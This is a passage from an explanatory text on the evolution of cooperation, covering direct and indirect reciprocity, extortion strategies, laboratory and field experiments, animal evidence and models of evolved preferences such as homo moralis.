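| 2 | defects by mistake | helps | 3, −1 |
| 3 | helps | defects | −1, 3 |
| 4 | defects | helps | 3, −1 |
| 5 | helps | defects | −1, 3 |

Each player keeps copying the other, and their average payoff falls from 2 to 1. The pattern lasts until someone makes another mistake, which is as likely to produce mutual defection as to restore mutual help. In a very long game with rare mistakes, the players spend about a quarter of the time helping each other, a quarter defecting on each other, and half taking turns to help.

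### Two ways to recover

Generous tit-for-tat always helps after the partner has helped, and also helps with some probability q after the partner has defected, which breaks the cycle of retaliation. If q is 1/3, a mistake starts a run of one-sided defections that lasts three rounds on average, including the mistake.

A higher q restores cooperation sooner but makes defection more tempting. In a game with no foreseeable end, a player who always defects against generous tit-for-tat gets bq per round, and one who always helps gets b − c. Defecting doesn't pay as long as bq ≤ b − c, so the maximum forgiveness is

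q = 1 − c/b

or 2/3 with b = 3 and c = 1. The limit is lower if the game may end soon. Defecting saves c now and reduces the chance of receiving b in the next round from 1 to q, so q can be at most 1 − c/(δb). This is 0.63 at δ = 0.9, 1/3 at δ = 0.5, and zero at δ = 1/3, where the players cannot afford any forgiveness.

A player using win-stay lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 2 or 3 and switches after 0 or −1, so its next move depends on what both players just did. Suppose two such players, A and B, are helping each other and A defects by mistake. A gets 3 and defects again, while B gets −1 and switches to defecting. Both then get 0, so both switch back to helping in the next round.

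Win-stay lose-shift also exploits partners who always help. If it defects against one by accident, it gets a payoff of 3 and keeps defecting. Unconditional helpers therefore cannot drift into a win-stay lose-shift population, although they can drift into a tit-for-tat population.

The weakness of win-stay lose-shift is that it helps a persistent defector every second round. The defector averages 1.5, which is less than the 2 it would get from mutual help. But if b were only 1.5, the defector would average 0.75, which is more than the 0.5 from mutual help. Win-stay lose-shift also needs longer games than tit-for-tat. Defecting against it brings 3 and then 0, instead of 2 and then 2, so helping is at least as good only if 2 + 2δ is at least 3, which means δ must be at least 1/2.

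### Extortion

In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player can sometimes fix the relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. They called these strategies "zero-determinant", after a step in the proof. Some are extortionate, meaning they guarantee the player who uses them a larger share of the gains.

The donation game has a simple example. The extortioner helps with probability 5/7 after the partner has helped, and never after the partner has defected. If the partner helps in a fraction y of rounds, the extortioner helps in 5y/7 of them. Over a long game their average payoffs are

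extortioner: 3y − 5y/7 = 16y/7

partner: 3(5y/7) − y = 8y/7

The extortioner always gets twice as much as the partner, however often the partner helps. Each time the partner helps, it loses 1 and gets back 15/7 on average, so its best response is to help in every round. It then averages 1.14 per round and the extortioner 2.29. A partner who learns by trial and error would move towards this outcome, since anything that raises its own payoff also raises the extortioner's.

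Two extortioners do badly together. Each helps only 5/7 as often as the other, so helping dies out and both end up with 0.

Generous zero-determinant strategies do the reverse. With generous tit-for-tat at q = 2/7, for example, both players average 2 if the partner always helps. Otherwise, the generous player falls short of 2 by twice as much as its partner does. The table below shows the row player's long-run average payoff when the two types meet.

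| | Against an extortioner | Against a generous player |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 0 | 1.33 |
| **Generous player** | 0.67 | 2 |

When an extortioner meets a generous player, the extortioner gets twice as much. But against either type of partner, a generous player gets more than an extortioner would, so generosity spreads in a large population that mixes at random. *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) found that generous strategies can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy in all but the smallest populations.

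According to *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012), coercive strategies evolve into less coercive ones, but can be stable if their users recognise each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion does much better when the two players come from separate populations, such as a host species and the organisms that live inside it. Extortioners in the same population then don't have to play against each other as they become more common.

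### Partners and rivals

Hilbe and colleagues place most of the well-known strategies in one of two classes. A partner aims for mutual help, and makes sure that anyone who refuses gets less than mutual help would have brought. A rival aims to get at least as much as any opponent. When δ is high and helping is valuable enough, tit-for-tat, its generous version, win-stay lose-shift and Grim are partners. Extortioners and players who always defect are rivals. Always helping belongs to neither class, because the other player can accept the help and never return it.

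No strategy can be both a partner and a rival if the expected number of rounds is finite. A partner never defects first. In a population of rivals, no one ever helps, because a rival never helps first.

Selection favours rivals in small populations, where reducing others' payoffs matters almost as much as raising one's own. Suppose one extortioner joins a population of generous players and everyone plays everyone else. The extortioner averages 1.33 whatever the population's size. In a population of two, its only opponent gets 0.67. In a population of three, each generous player gets 2 from the other and 0.67 from the extortioner, for the same average of 1.33. In a population of ten, the generous players average 1.85, more than the extortioner. Spite between individuals of negative relatedness depends on population size for a similar reason.

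Short games also favour rivals, because no strategy can make helping worthwhile if δ is below c/b. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, partners did best when helping brought large benefits, populations were large and players rarely made mistakes.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* found that mutation also affects cooperation in donation games where the cost is close to the benefit. With strong selection and between 0.5% and 5% of players trying a random new strategy at each update, populations of 1,000 cooperated nearly all the time. In populations of 100, more mutation shortened the periods of cooperation. Cooperation usually ended because reciprocators drifted towards being too lenient, and a variety of strategies slowed this drift in the larger populations.

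### Repeated games in the laboratory

In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 participants. Pairs of participants played a Prisoner's Dilemma for money. In the repeated versions, each round had a known probability of being followed by another. When a game ended, participants started a new one, usually with someone else, so they could learn from experience.

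The survey includes estimates of the percentage of players who would help in the first round of a game with payoffs in the same proportions as the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1.

| δ | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

These are predictions from a statistical model fitted to all the experiments, not observed rates. Beginners barely respond to δ, but experienced players respond strongly. Earlier studies had found only a weak effect of repetition, probably because each participant played just one repeated game under each set of conditions.

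The general form of the condition δb ≥ c, which applies to any Prisoner's Dilemma, was necessary for much cooperation but not sufficient. By the seventh game, 14% of participants cooperated in the first round when δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, and 49% when it was high enough. Cooperation became common only when reciprocating would leave a player better off even if many of the other players were defectors. Two-thirds of the choices came from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote, but they report that the main results also hold in other researchers' data.

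The survey also covers 17 sets of conditions in which researchers either asked participants for their strategies or inferred them from their choices. Always defecting, Grim and tit-for-tat together made up most of the strategies in 15 of the 17. Win-stay lose-shift, which often succeeds in simulations, was never common. This may be because most of the experiments carried out players' choices without errors, so its ability to recover from mistakes was of little use.

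Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had people play against either an extortionate or a generous computer program, without telling them what their opponent was. The extortionate programs beat every human opponent but earned less than the generous ones. People refused to cooperate fully with them, even though this reduced their own earnings.

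This defence against extortion depends on people's sense of fairness. In another experiment, participants who were told that their opponent was a computer program cooperated equally with extortionate and generous programs. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortion can also withstand punishment when competitive players receive a bonus. In a further experiment, one player could replace a partner every ten rounds with someone who was waiting to play and earning nothing. Players with this power got their partners to cooperate while cooperating much less themselves.

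### Food sharing in vampire bats

Vampire bats feed only on blood, and a bat that fails to feed may receive a regurgitated meal from a roost-mate. A meal is probably worth much more to a starving bat than to one that has just fed, so b likely exceeds c. The bats also meet repeatedly. According to *Social Grooming in Bats*, females live in stable groups of 8 to 12 adults and recognise each other. They also spend 14 times as long grooming one another as the four other group-living species in the study.

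The review *Reciprocity* reports that field studies found a correlation between the help that bats give and the help they receive. But kin selection predicts the same correlation. Relatedness is mutual, so two sisters who feed each other only because they are sisters would also show it. In later experiments, researchers removed one bat from a captive colony, kept it without food for a day, returned it and recorded who fed it. The fast ensured that the bat needed help, but the helpers could still be its relatives.

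Housing strangers together is one way to separate the two explanations. For *Non-kin adoption in the common vampire bat*, researchers caught groups of nine, seven and eight bats at three sites 120 to 340 km apart and released them into one cage. Bats from different sites were unrelated and had never met, so helping each other could not benefit kin. However, rules that evolved for helping kin can also lead animals to help non-kin, as when birds feed cuckoos. A bat with the rule "feed your roost-mates" would also feed strangers in a cage.

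Ripperger and Carter (2021) write in *Social foraging in vampire bats is predicted by long-term cooperative relationships* that female vampire bats often feed roost-mates they have a social bond with, whether or not they are related. So kinship doesn't fully explain the feeding, but this doesn't show that the bats play anything like tit-for-tat. That would require evidence that a bat stops feeding a partner who stops feeding it. *The smell of hunger* mentions another possibility, generalised reciprocity, in which a bat that has received help becomes more willing to help any other bat.

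An experiment with pied flycatchers tested more directly whether help depends on past help. These birds "mob" owls, attacking them as a group to drive them away. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe how Krams and colleagues gave 32 pairs a choice between two neighbouring pairs, each with an owl nearby. One had previously helped them against an owl and the other had refused. Thirty pairs went to the neighbours who had helped, none went to the others, and two stayed at their own nest.

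*Game theory in biology* suggests that birds may join a mob for their own benefit, since they also gain if the predator leaves. That could explain why the flycatchers joined a mob, but not why they avoided the neighbours who had refused to help. Still, the article cites a review of animal societies which concluded that firm evidence of reciprocity is rare, and that other explanations, such as coercion and immediate mutual benefit, are more important.

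Mistakes may be one reason reciprocity is rare. Arizona State University's *Reciprocal cooperation is not just a game* describes work by Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd, who emphasise errors of perception, in which partners disagree about what happened. If A believes it helped but B believes A defected, B retaliates, and A sees the retaliation as unprovoked. Mathew and Boyd argue that humans can resolve such disputes because third parties judge who was in the wrong.

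### Reciprocity without concern for the other

Every calculation above assumes selfish players, with α = 0. Axelrod (1992) writes in *Citation Classic Commentary* that he was asking how cooperation can emerge "in a world of egoists". Players don't need to care about each other to satisfy δb ≥ c, forgive mistakes or punish defectors.

People may well care about those they exchange favours with. Trivers suggested that gratitude, sympathy and some aspects of guilt evolved because they regulate reciprocity. But in laboratory experiments, generosity predicts little about who cooperates in repeated games. Dreber and colleagues, whose work Dal Bó and Fréchette discuss, measured generosity by how much money participants gave to someone who could not respond. This amount was related to cooperation only when δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium. When δ was high enough, generous participants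 cooperated no more than others, and most players said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run.

Reuben and Suetens tested this motive by having players make two choices in each round, one that applied if the round was the last and one that applied if it was not. Players cooperated less if the round was the last, and few cooperated then even when they knew that their partner was cooperating in that round. A selfish reciprocator should behave this way, since the last round is a one-off game.

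## When does it pay to help someone who will never repay you?

Someone who gives blood will probably never meet the recipient, so neither kinship nor a returned favour explains the gift. The biologist Richard Alexander suggested that third parties can return the favour instead, and argued that moral systems grew out of this indirect reciprocity. Nowak and Sigmund's *The dynamics of indirect reciprocity* (1998) starts from his argument and is one of two papers in which they turned the idea into a mathematical model.

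### Image scoring

In the model, individuals meet at random, one as donor and the other as recipient, and the same two may never meet again. Everyone has an image score, which rises by one point when they help and falls by one when they refuse. Discriminators help only recipients whose score is high enough.

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) derives the condition for helping from a simpler version with two types of player. Defectors never help, and discriminators help unless they know that the other player is a defector. Discriminators know the other player's reputation with probability q. If each player is the donor once and the recipient once, the row player's payoffs are as follows.

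| | Meets a discriminator | Meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Discriminator** | b − c | −c(1 − q) |
| **Defector** | b(1 − q) | 0 |

A rare defector among discriminators gets b(1 − q), because they help only when they don't know its reputation. The discriminators get b − c from each other. They do better than the defector when b − c > b − qb, which simplifies to

qb > c

Suppose helping gives the recipient b = 3 and takes c = 1 from the helper, and q is the probability of knowing another player's reputation. Discriminators, who refuse to help known defectors, do better than a lone defector only if q is above c/b = 1/3. At q = 1/2 the discriminators get 2 each and the defector gets 1.5, but at q = 1/4 the defector gets 2.25 and the discriminators still get 2. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998) gives the same condition, q > c/b.

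According to *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, the condition is easier to meet when people can choose their partners. Someone who knows the reputations of 20% of a town has a q of 0.2 if they meet residents at random, which is below the required 1/3, but a q of 1 if they deal only with the people they know about.

### Why image scoring undermines itself

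The calculation assumes that discriminators who refuse to help a defector still look like discriminators to everyone else. But an image score counts every refusal against the person who refused.

Suppose Dan has never helped anyone. Ruth meets Dan while Mia watches, and then Mia meets Ruth. Helping takes 1 point from the helper and gives the recipient 3. For simplicity, Mia judges Ruth only by her latest act. If Ruth refuses to help Dan, Mia refuses to help her, and Ruth ends with 0. If Ruth helps Dan, she loses 1 point but gains 3 when Mia helps her, so she ends with 2. Ruth therefore does better by helping Dan. Mia has a similar incentive to help, because refusing Ruth would damage her own reputation.

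The problem doesn't depend on these numbers. Under this rule, helping lowers your payoff by c and brings an expected qb in later help, whoever the recipient is. Helping everybody therefore beats discriminating if qb is greater than c, and helping nobody does if it is smaller. No value of q makes it worthwhile to help good people and refuse bad ones, yet defection is advantageous unless someone refuses to help defectors.

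Nowak and Sigmund recognised part of this weakness. In their model, discriminators can resist defectors, but individuals who help everyone can spread among the discriminators by chance. Mistakes make this worse because each accidental refusal creates a bad score that others must respond to. According to *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity*, Leimar and Hammerstein, and Panchanathan and Boyd, showed that image scoring does not keep cooperation stable once donors sometimes fail to help by mistake.

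### Standing and the leading eight

The economist Robert Sugden had already described a rule that avoids the problem. Everyone starts in good standing and loses it by refusing to help someone in good standing. Refusing to help someone in bad standing doesn't affect one's own standing. Under this rule, Ruth can turn Dan away and still receive help from Mia.

| Ruth's total payoff | Refuses Dan | Helps Dan |
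|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | 0 | 2 |
| **Standing** | 3 | 2 |

Rules of this kind are called social norms, and they differ in how much information they use. A first-order norm, such as image scoring, depends only on what the donor did. A second-order norm also depends on the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's previous reputation. If reputations are either good or bad, a third-order norm assigns the donor a new reputation in each of eight situations (two acts, two kinds of recipient and two kinds of donor), so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible norms.

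Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched these norms systematically and found eight that maintain cooperation despite mistakes, now known as the "leading eight". One of them, stern-judging, emerged in Pacheco, Santos and Chalub's model of natural selection acting on both individuals and groups (*Stern-Judging*, 2006). The table gives the donor's new reputation.

| Donor was | Recipient is | Donor helps | Donor refuses |
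|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Bad |
| Bad | Good | Good | Bad |
| Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Bad | Bad | Bad | Good |

Under all of the leading eight norms, helping a good person is good, refusing to help one is bad, and a good person may refuse to help a bad one (the first two rows and the last cell of the third). The other three verdicts can each be good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms. Stern-judging does not depend on the donor's previous reputation, so it is a second-order norm. It is harsh, but someone with a bad reputation can regain a good one with a single correct act.

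Murase and Hilbe (2023) explain in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* that when everyone has the same information, populations that use the "leading eight" norms cooperate fully and resist invasion by other norms. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) later identified every norm that is stable when reputations are public and errors occur, and recovered the leading eight as a special case.

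### When observers disagree

Reputation is public when everyone holds the same opinion of each person, as if a central authority kept the records. In 2018 Christian Hilbe, Laura Schmid and three co-authors examined what happens when information is instead private, noisy and incomplete. The leading eight then sustain less cooperation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that this happens because one misjudgement leads to others.

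For example, Ann and Ben both use stern judging and watch Carl help a good neighbour, but Ann mistakes the help for a refusal. She now thinks Carl is bad, while Ben thinks he is good. Dina, who also thinks Carl is good, then helps him. Ann judges Dina bad for helping a bad person, and Ben judges her good. Ann and Ben now disagree about two people, although Ann made only one mistake.

The spread of disagreement can be calculated. Suppose that everyone acts once per round, all observers see every act, and each misjudges 1% of them. Let d be the share of people about whom two observers disagree, and e the chance that exactly one of them misjudges an act, which is about 2%. If they disagree about a recipient, they also disagree about the donor unless one of them makes a mistake. If they agree about the recipient, they agree about the donor unless one makes a mistake. In the next round the share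 is therefore

d′ = d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e

This is larger than d whenever d is below 1/2. Starting from complete agreement, the two observers disagree on a quarter of the population after 17 rounds, and eventually on about half. If mistakes are rarer, disagreement reaches the same level more slowly.

Once d reaches 1/2, Ann's opinion of someone is independent of Ben's, and everyone looks good to half of the others whatever they do. Discriminators then receive help half the time and give it half the time, for an average payoff of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. Defectors also receive help half the time but give none, so they average 1.5. Defectors do better even though everyone sees everything (q = 1) and the benefit of helping is three times the cost.

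Some of the leading eight norms are less fragile. Under a version of standing that always counts helping as good, Ann and Ben would both judge Dina good if she helped Carl, whatever they thought of him. They would disagree about her only if she refused. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* found that the eight norms recover from a single disagreement at different speeds, and that the key factor is the reputation each norm assigns to a good donor who helps a bad recipient. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki's 2023 paper, *Evolutionary stability of cooperation by the leading eight norms in indirect reciprocity*, still described the stability of cooperation under private judgement as an open question.

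### Ways to restore agreement

Gossip lets observers compare opinions. If conversation settled one in five of Ann and Ben's disagreements each round, the share of people they disagreed about would level off at about 7% instead of 50%. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (2024) studies this kind of remedy. But gossip has to be honest to work, and gossipers may gain by lying about a competitor. Honest gossip is therefore another form of help that needs an explanation. Gossipers may be honest to protect their own reputations for honesty.

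A public institution, such as a credit bureau, can keep one record for everybody. It will make mistakes too, but everyone will share them, so a mistake about Carl won't cause a disagreement about Dina. This restores the agreement that the leading eight depend on, as long as people trust the institution and use its verdicts.

Observers can also overlook some refusals, much as generous tit-for-tat does. If they overlook a fraction g of the refusals they see, a donor who refuses loses only q(1 − g)b in later help, and this loss must still exceed c. With b = 3 and c = 1, observers can overlook up to two-thirds of refusals when q = 1, but only one-third when q = 1/2.

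A quantitative score, with more than two levels, also makes single mistakes matter less. If Carl's score should be +15 but Ann mistakes one act of help for a refusal, she scores him +13 and still helps him. Schmid and colleagues argued in 2023 that quantitative assessment can stabilise indirect reciprocity under imperfect information. However, *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* found that when reputations respond weakly to behaviour, cooperation is stable only if helping brings a larger benefit relative to its cost. The model also departs from the simple rule qb > c, because incomplete observation mainly affects how quickly reputations settle and hardly changes whether cooperation is stable.

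### Groups larger than two

A donor with a single recipient can refuse that person alone, but in a group, refusing to help a defector usually means refusing everyone else too. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, studied this problem in a public goods game with three players. Each player decides whether to pay 1 into a pool, which is multiplied by R and divided equally among all three. With R = 2, a contributor gets back only two-thirds of their own payment, but everyone makes a net gain of 1 if all three contribute.

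Reputations were public, and each norm determined a player's new reputation from their action, their current reputation and those of the other two players. With R = 2 and error rates of 2%, Wei and colleagues found 656 evolutionarily stable combinations of a norm and a cooperative strategy. In 128 of these, players earned more than 91% of the payoff from full cooperation without errors. All 128 followed the rule "all good, help; one bad, halt", under which players contribute if both of the others have good reputations, and a good player withholds if exactly one of the others is bad.

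As R fell, the number of stable combinations dropped to 250 at R = 1.5 and to just these 128 at R = 1.1. Wei and colleagues call the rule necessary and sufficient for cooperation, but at R = 2 the other 528 combinations were cooperative and stable without following it. The rule seems necessary only when cooperation brings small gains or has to be highly efficient.

The rule could also work poorly in large groups. If 5% of people have bad reputations, a player's partners all have good ones 90% of the time in a group of three, but only 63% of the time in a group of ten. Wei and colleagues found a similar pattern in groups of four.

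With two players, each combination leads to a single long-run share of good reputations, wherever the population starts. With three, 12 of the 128 have a tipping point. Below a certain share of good reputations, people with bad ones rarely meet enough good partners to redeem themselves, and almost everyone ends up bad. Oddly, observers who mistakenly judge some people good can help a population escape from this state. (Two language models that Wei and colleagues asked to judge players mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, much like image scoring.)

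### How people use reputations

*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) tested indirect reciprocity with eight groups of ten Swiss students. The students played under pseudonyms, and each was a donor once and a recipient once in each of six rounds. After seeing all the recipient's earlier decisions, a donor could pay 2 Swiss francs to give the recipient 4, knowing that the recipient would have no chance to repay them. In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing.

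This result fits both image scoring and standing, so Milinski and colleagues ran a test in 2001 to separate them. Each group contained six participants and a seventh player who, on the experimenters' instructions, always refused to help. Participants who refused to help this player were penalised almost as often as image scoring predicted, although under the standing model they should have kept their good reputation. They also helped others more, as if to repair their score.

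People therefore seemed to use the rule that, in theory, undermines itself. Milinski suggests an explanation in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*. To know whether a refusal was justified, an observer needs to know the recipient's standing, which depends on that person's earlier decisions and on the standing of the people they refused, and so on. One missing fact can make the refusal impossible to judge, whereas a score of +15 remains useful even when a few acts are missing. *Helping in humans and other animals* reports that more recent experiments have found that people consider the context of helpful acts, so the evidence is mixed.

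Another experiment gave each participant two pseudonyms. Participants used one in a helping game and in some rounds of a separate public goods game, and the other only in the remaining rounds of the public goods game. They contributed much more under the name used in both games, because a bad reputation under that name could lead others to refuse them help later.

Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) studied this question outside the laboratory in *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, working with a Californian electricity company. Customers could volunteer to have their air conditioning restricted at times of high demand, which helps to prevent blackouts. Residents signed up on sheets posted in a shared area, usually near their mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, and others only for a code that hid the resident's identity.

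| Residents | Anonymous sheet | Named sheet |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,408 | 3.0% | 8.8% |
| In apartment buildings | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| In houses | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Owners | 2.4% | 9.9% |
| Renters | 4.5% | 5.9% |

Offering $25 raised participation by only about 0.9 percentage points. Yoeli and colleagues estimated that the company would have needed to pay $174 to match the effect of names, assuming that the effect of money is proportional to the amount. Names had a larger effect on owners and apartment residents, who probably see more of their neighbours in the long run. This suggests that concern for reputation contributed to the effect, though these groups may differ in other ways.

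A further 1,005 residents received letters that did not describe the programme as a public good. For them, names had a smaller effect, raising participation from 6.1% to 8.6%. Yoeli and colleagues regard this as further evidence for indirect reciprocity, since people should gain a good reputation only from acts that others consider helpful. But participation on the named sheets was almost the same with both letters. The effect of names differed mainly because fewer people signed up on the anonymous sheets after reading that the programme would benefit everyone, which the theory doesn't explain. The evidence that the effect differed at all was also weak (p = 0.098).

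The experiment also didn't measure whether neighbours later treated volunteers better. *Helping in humans and other animals* criticises some claims about indirect reciprocity in everyday life on similar grounds, because showing that people care about their reputation doesn't show that others voluntarily reward a good one. Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested for this reward directly. On a website where members exchange free services, they created new profiles that differed only in their history of serving others, and sent requests to members around the world. Members were more likely to grant requests from profiles with a history of helping.

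Such rewards depend on local norms. Yoeli and colleagues describe a laboratory game in which Americans gave a lot when their contributions were visible, but Romanian students, who did not penalise those who gave little, did not.

### Three conditions with the same form

Kin selection favors helping when r > c/b, direct reciprocity when δ > c/b, and indirect reciprocity when q > c/b. In 2006, Nowak presented these three conditions together with those for selection between groups and on networks. The table compares the three mechanisms when r, δ and q are all 1/2, with the payoffs for direct reciprocity divided by the expected number of rounds.

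| | Helper among helpers | Defector among helpers | Helper among defectors | Defector among defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kin selection** | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Direct reciprocity** | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| **Indirect reciprocity** | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

In all three cases, defectors cannot invade a population of helpers. But only kin selection lets helping spread when helpers are very rare, because some of their partners are relatives who also help. Rare reciprocators lose to defectors, so defection remains stable for any δ or q below 1. Equal values of q and δ require the same share of reciprocators to overcome defectors. *Correction to ‘Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes’* (Ito and Tanimoto, 2020) describes the difference in terms of two motives for defecting. Both forms of reciprocity reduce the temptation to exploit a helper, while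 kin selection also reduces the risk of being exploited.

Hamilton's rule already includes any way in which helpers come to meet helpers, whereas the condition for indirect reciprocity assumes that reputations accurately separate helpers from defectors. Image scoring doesn't ensure this, and private mistakes can prevent it. So q > c/b is necessary in Nowak's model but doesn't guarantee cooperation when people have to judge each other's acts.

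The letter b also refers to different people's gains, the recipient's in rb and the helper's later gain in δb and qb. Suppose a gift costs the giver 1 and turns out to be useless, but onlookers still count it as help. Kin selection acts against such gifts even between siblings, because rb is 0. With q = 1/2 and later help worth 3, the giver's reputation still brings an expected 1.5. If instead the gift is worth 3 to a sibling but nobody else ever hears of it, kin selection favours giving it, and reputation brings the giver nothing.

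## Does selection produce agents that care, or only agents that cooperate?

None of the three conditions for helping depends on what the helper wants. With b = 3 and c = 1, kin selection favours helping a full sibling whether the helper loves the sibling or follows a fixed rule, as a worker ant presumably does. We can test whether selection favours caring only with a model in which preferences also evolve.

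Economists model the evolution of preferences with the "indirect evolutionary approach", which Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced in 1992. Each player inherits a preference, such as a weight α on the other's payoff. Players meet in pairs, and each chooses the action that maximises their own utility. Their payoffs then determine how many offspring they have. Utility has no direct effect on reproduction, so a preference can spread only by changing what its owner does or how others respond to its owner.

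### When others can see what you want

Suppose two people work on a joint project in which each one's effort makes the other's more productive. Someone who works x hours with a partner who works y hours gets a payoff of

x(10 + 2y/3 − x)

A selfish player does best by working 5 + y/3 hours, so two selfish players work 7.5 hours each and get a payoff of about 56.3 each. A player with α = 1/2 works 5 + y/2 hours. If this altruist meets a selfish partner and each knows what the other wants, the altruist works 9 hours and the partner works 8. The altruist works more than would maximize its own payoff given the partner's hours, but its effort gives the partner a reason to work more too, so the altruist gets 57, slightly more than if both were selfish.

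If the partner can't see the altruist's preference and nearly everyone is selfish, the partner expects a selfish colleague and works only 7.5 hours. The altruist then works 8.75 hours and gets a payoff of 54.7. The table compares average payoffs.

| | Preferences visible | Preferences hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare altruist among selfish players** | 57.0 | 54.7 |
| **Selfish players with each other** | 56.3 | 56.3 |
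| **Rare selfish player among altruists** | 64.0 | 69.4 |
| **Altruists with each other** | 66.7 | 66.7 |

When players can see each other's preferences, altruists can invade a selfish population and selfish players cannot invade an altruistic one, but both results reverse when preferences are hidden.

The joint project is a game of strategic complements, in which more effort by one player gives the other a reason to make more effort, whereas in a game of strategic substitutes it gives the other a reason to make less. *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (Bester and Güth, 1994) found that whether selection favours altruism or selfishness depends on which kind of game people play. According to *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, Bolle and Possajennikov later extended the model to explain spite where one player's actions harm the other.

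For example, suppose two rival producers each earn x(10 − 2y/3 − x) from producing x units when the other produces y. If both are selfish, they earn 14.1 each. A visibly spiteful producer with α = −1/4 earns 14.3 against a selfish one, because it produces more and its rival responds by producing less.

This mechanism doesn't help an altruist in the donation game. A selfish player defects whatever its partner does, so an altruist with α = 1/2 who is paired with one helps and gets −1, whether or not its altruism is visible.

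A more selective preference can do better. Suppose a few players want to do whatever their partner does. With visibly selfish partners they defect and get 0, like everyone else. When two of them meet, helping each other satisfies both, and if they settle on it they get 2 each. Universal defection is therefore unstable. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) proves more generally that a stable outcome must be efficient when players can observe each other's preferences. When they cannot, it must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in payoffs, which in the donation game means mutual defection.

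Dekel and colleagues also considered players who sometimes see each other's preferences. Their conclusions mostly hold when players see these preferences almost always or almost never, but an inefficient equilibrium can break down even if they see them very rarely. For example, suppose a few players in the donation game help only those they recognise as their own kind, and recognise them 1% of the time. They average 0.01 × (3 − 1) = 0.02 when they meet each other, while selfish players get 0.

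These results assume that nobody can fake a preference. A selfish player who passed for one of these helpers would receive help without giving any, as a cheat with a green beard does.

### Siblings who know each other well

Siblings are related and can often see what the other wants, and both facts affect how much selection leads them to care about each other. In a 2010 paper, Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull modelled two siblings who work for an uncertain income and can share it. The stable weight that each sibling places on the other's payoff was less than their relatedness of 1/2, partly because a sibling who is known to share gives the other less reason to work.

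Alger and Weibull (2012), in *A generalization of Hamilton's rules*, found that players in social dilemmas cooperate less than Hamilton's rule predicts if their actions are substitutes, and more if their actions are complements.

The two earlier examples show how kinship and visibility combine. Let s be the number of extra hours the partner works when a player works one hour more. If no slightly different weight can invade, the stable weight is

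α = (r + s) / (1 + rs)

When the partner doesn't respond, s is 0 and α equals r, as in Hamilton's rule. Between unrelated players, r is 0 and α equals s, so selection favors concern for a stranger only to the extent that the stranger responds. The response depends on how much the partner cares, with s equal to (1 + α)/3 in the joint project and −(1 + α)/3 between the rival producers. Solving for α gives these stable weights.

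| | Strangers (r = 0) | Full siblings (r = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Joint project** | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| **No response** | 0 | 0.50 |
| **Rival producers** | −0.25 | 0.15 |

Siblings should therefore care about each other much more as colleagues than as competitors, although they are equally related in both cases.

### Homo moralis

In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) assumed that players cannot see each other's preferences, but that players with the same preference may meet more often than they would by chance. They allowed almost any preference, including altruism, spite and a dislike of inequality.

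Suppose nearly everyone plays x and a few mutants play y. Let r now be the chance that a mutant's partner is another mutant, which Alger and Weibull call the index of assortativity. For siblings it is 1/2, the same as their relatedness. The mutants' average payoff is

(1 − r)π(y | x) + rπ(y | y)

If nothing a mutant could play makes this larger than playing x does, no mutant can do better than the residents. Residents are therefore safe from invasion if they themselves want to maximise this expression. Alger and Weibull call an agent with such a preference *homo moralis*. Its utility from playing x against y is

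(1 − κ)π(x | y) + κπ(x | x)

The first term is the agent's actual payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way, which resembles Kant's principle that you should act only on rules you could want everybody to follow. The weight κ is the agent's degree of morality, from 0 for a selfish agent to 1 for a full Kantian.

Under some technical conditions, *homo moralis* with κ = r is stable against every type that behaves differently. Preferences that produce different behaviour are unstable, at least if they lead to a single way of playing. If players meet at random, r is 0 and selfishness is stable, as in the model by Dekel and colleagues.

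In the donation game, helping lowers the agent's actual payoff by c, whatever the partner does. If everyone acted the same way, helping would raise its payoff by b − c. The change in utility is

−(1 − κ)c + κ(b − c) = κb − c

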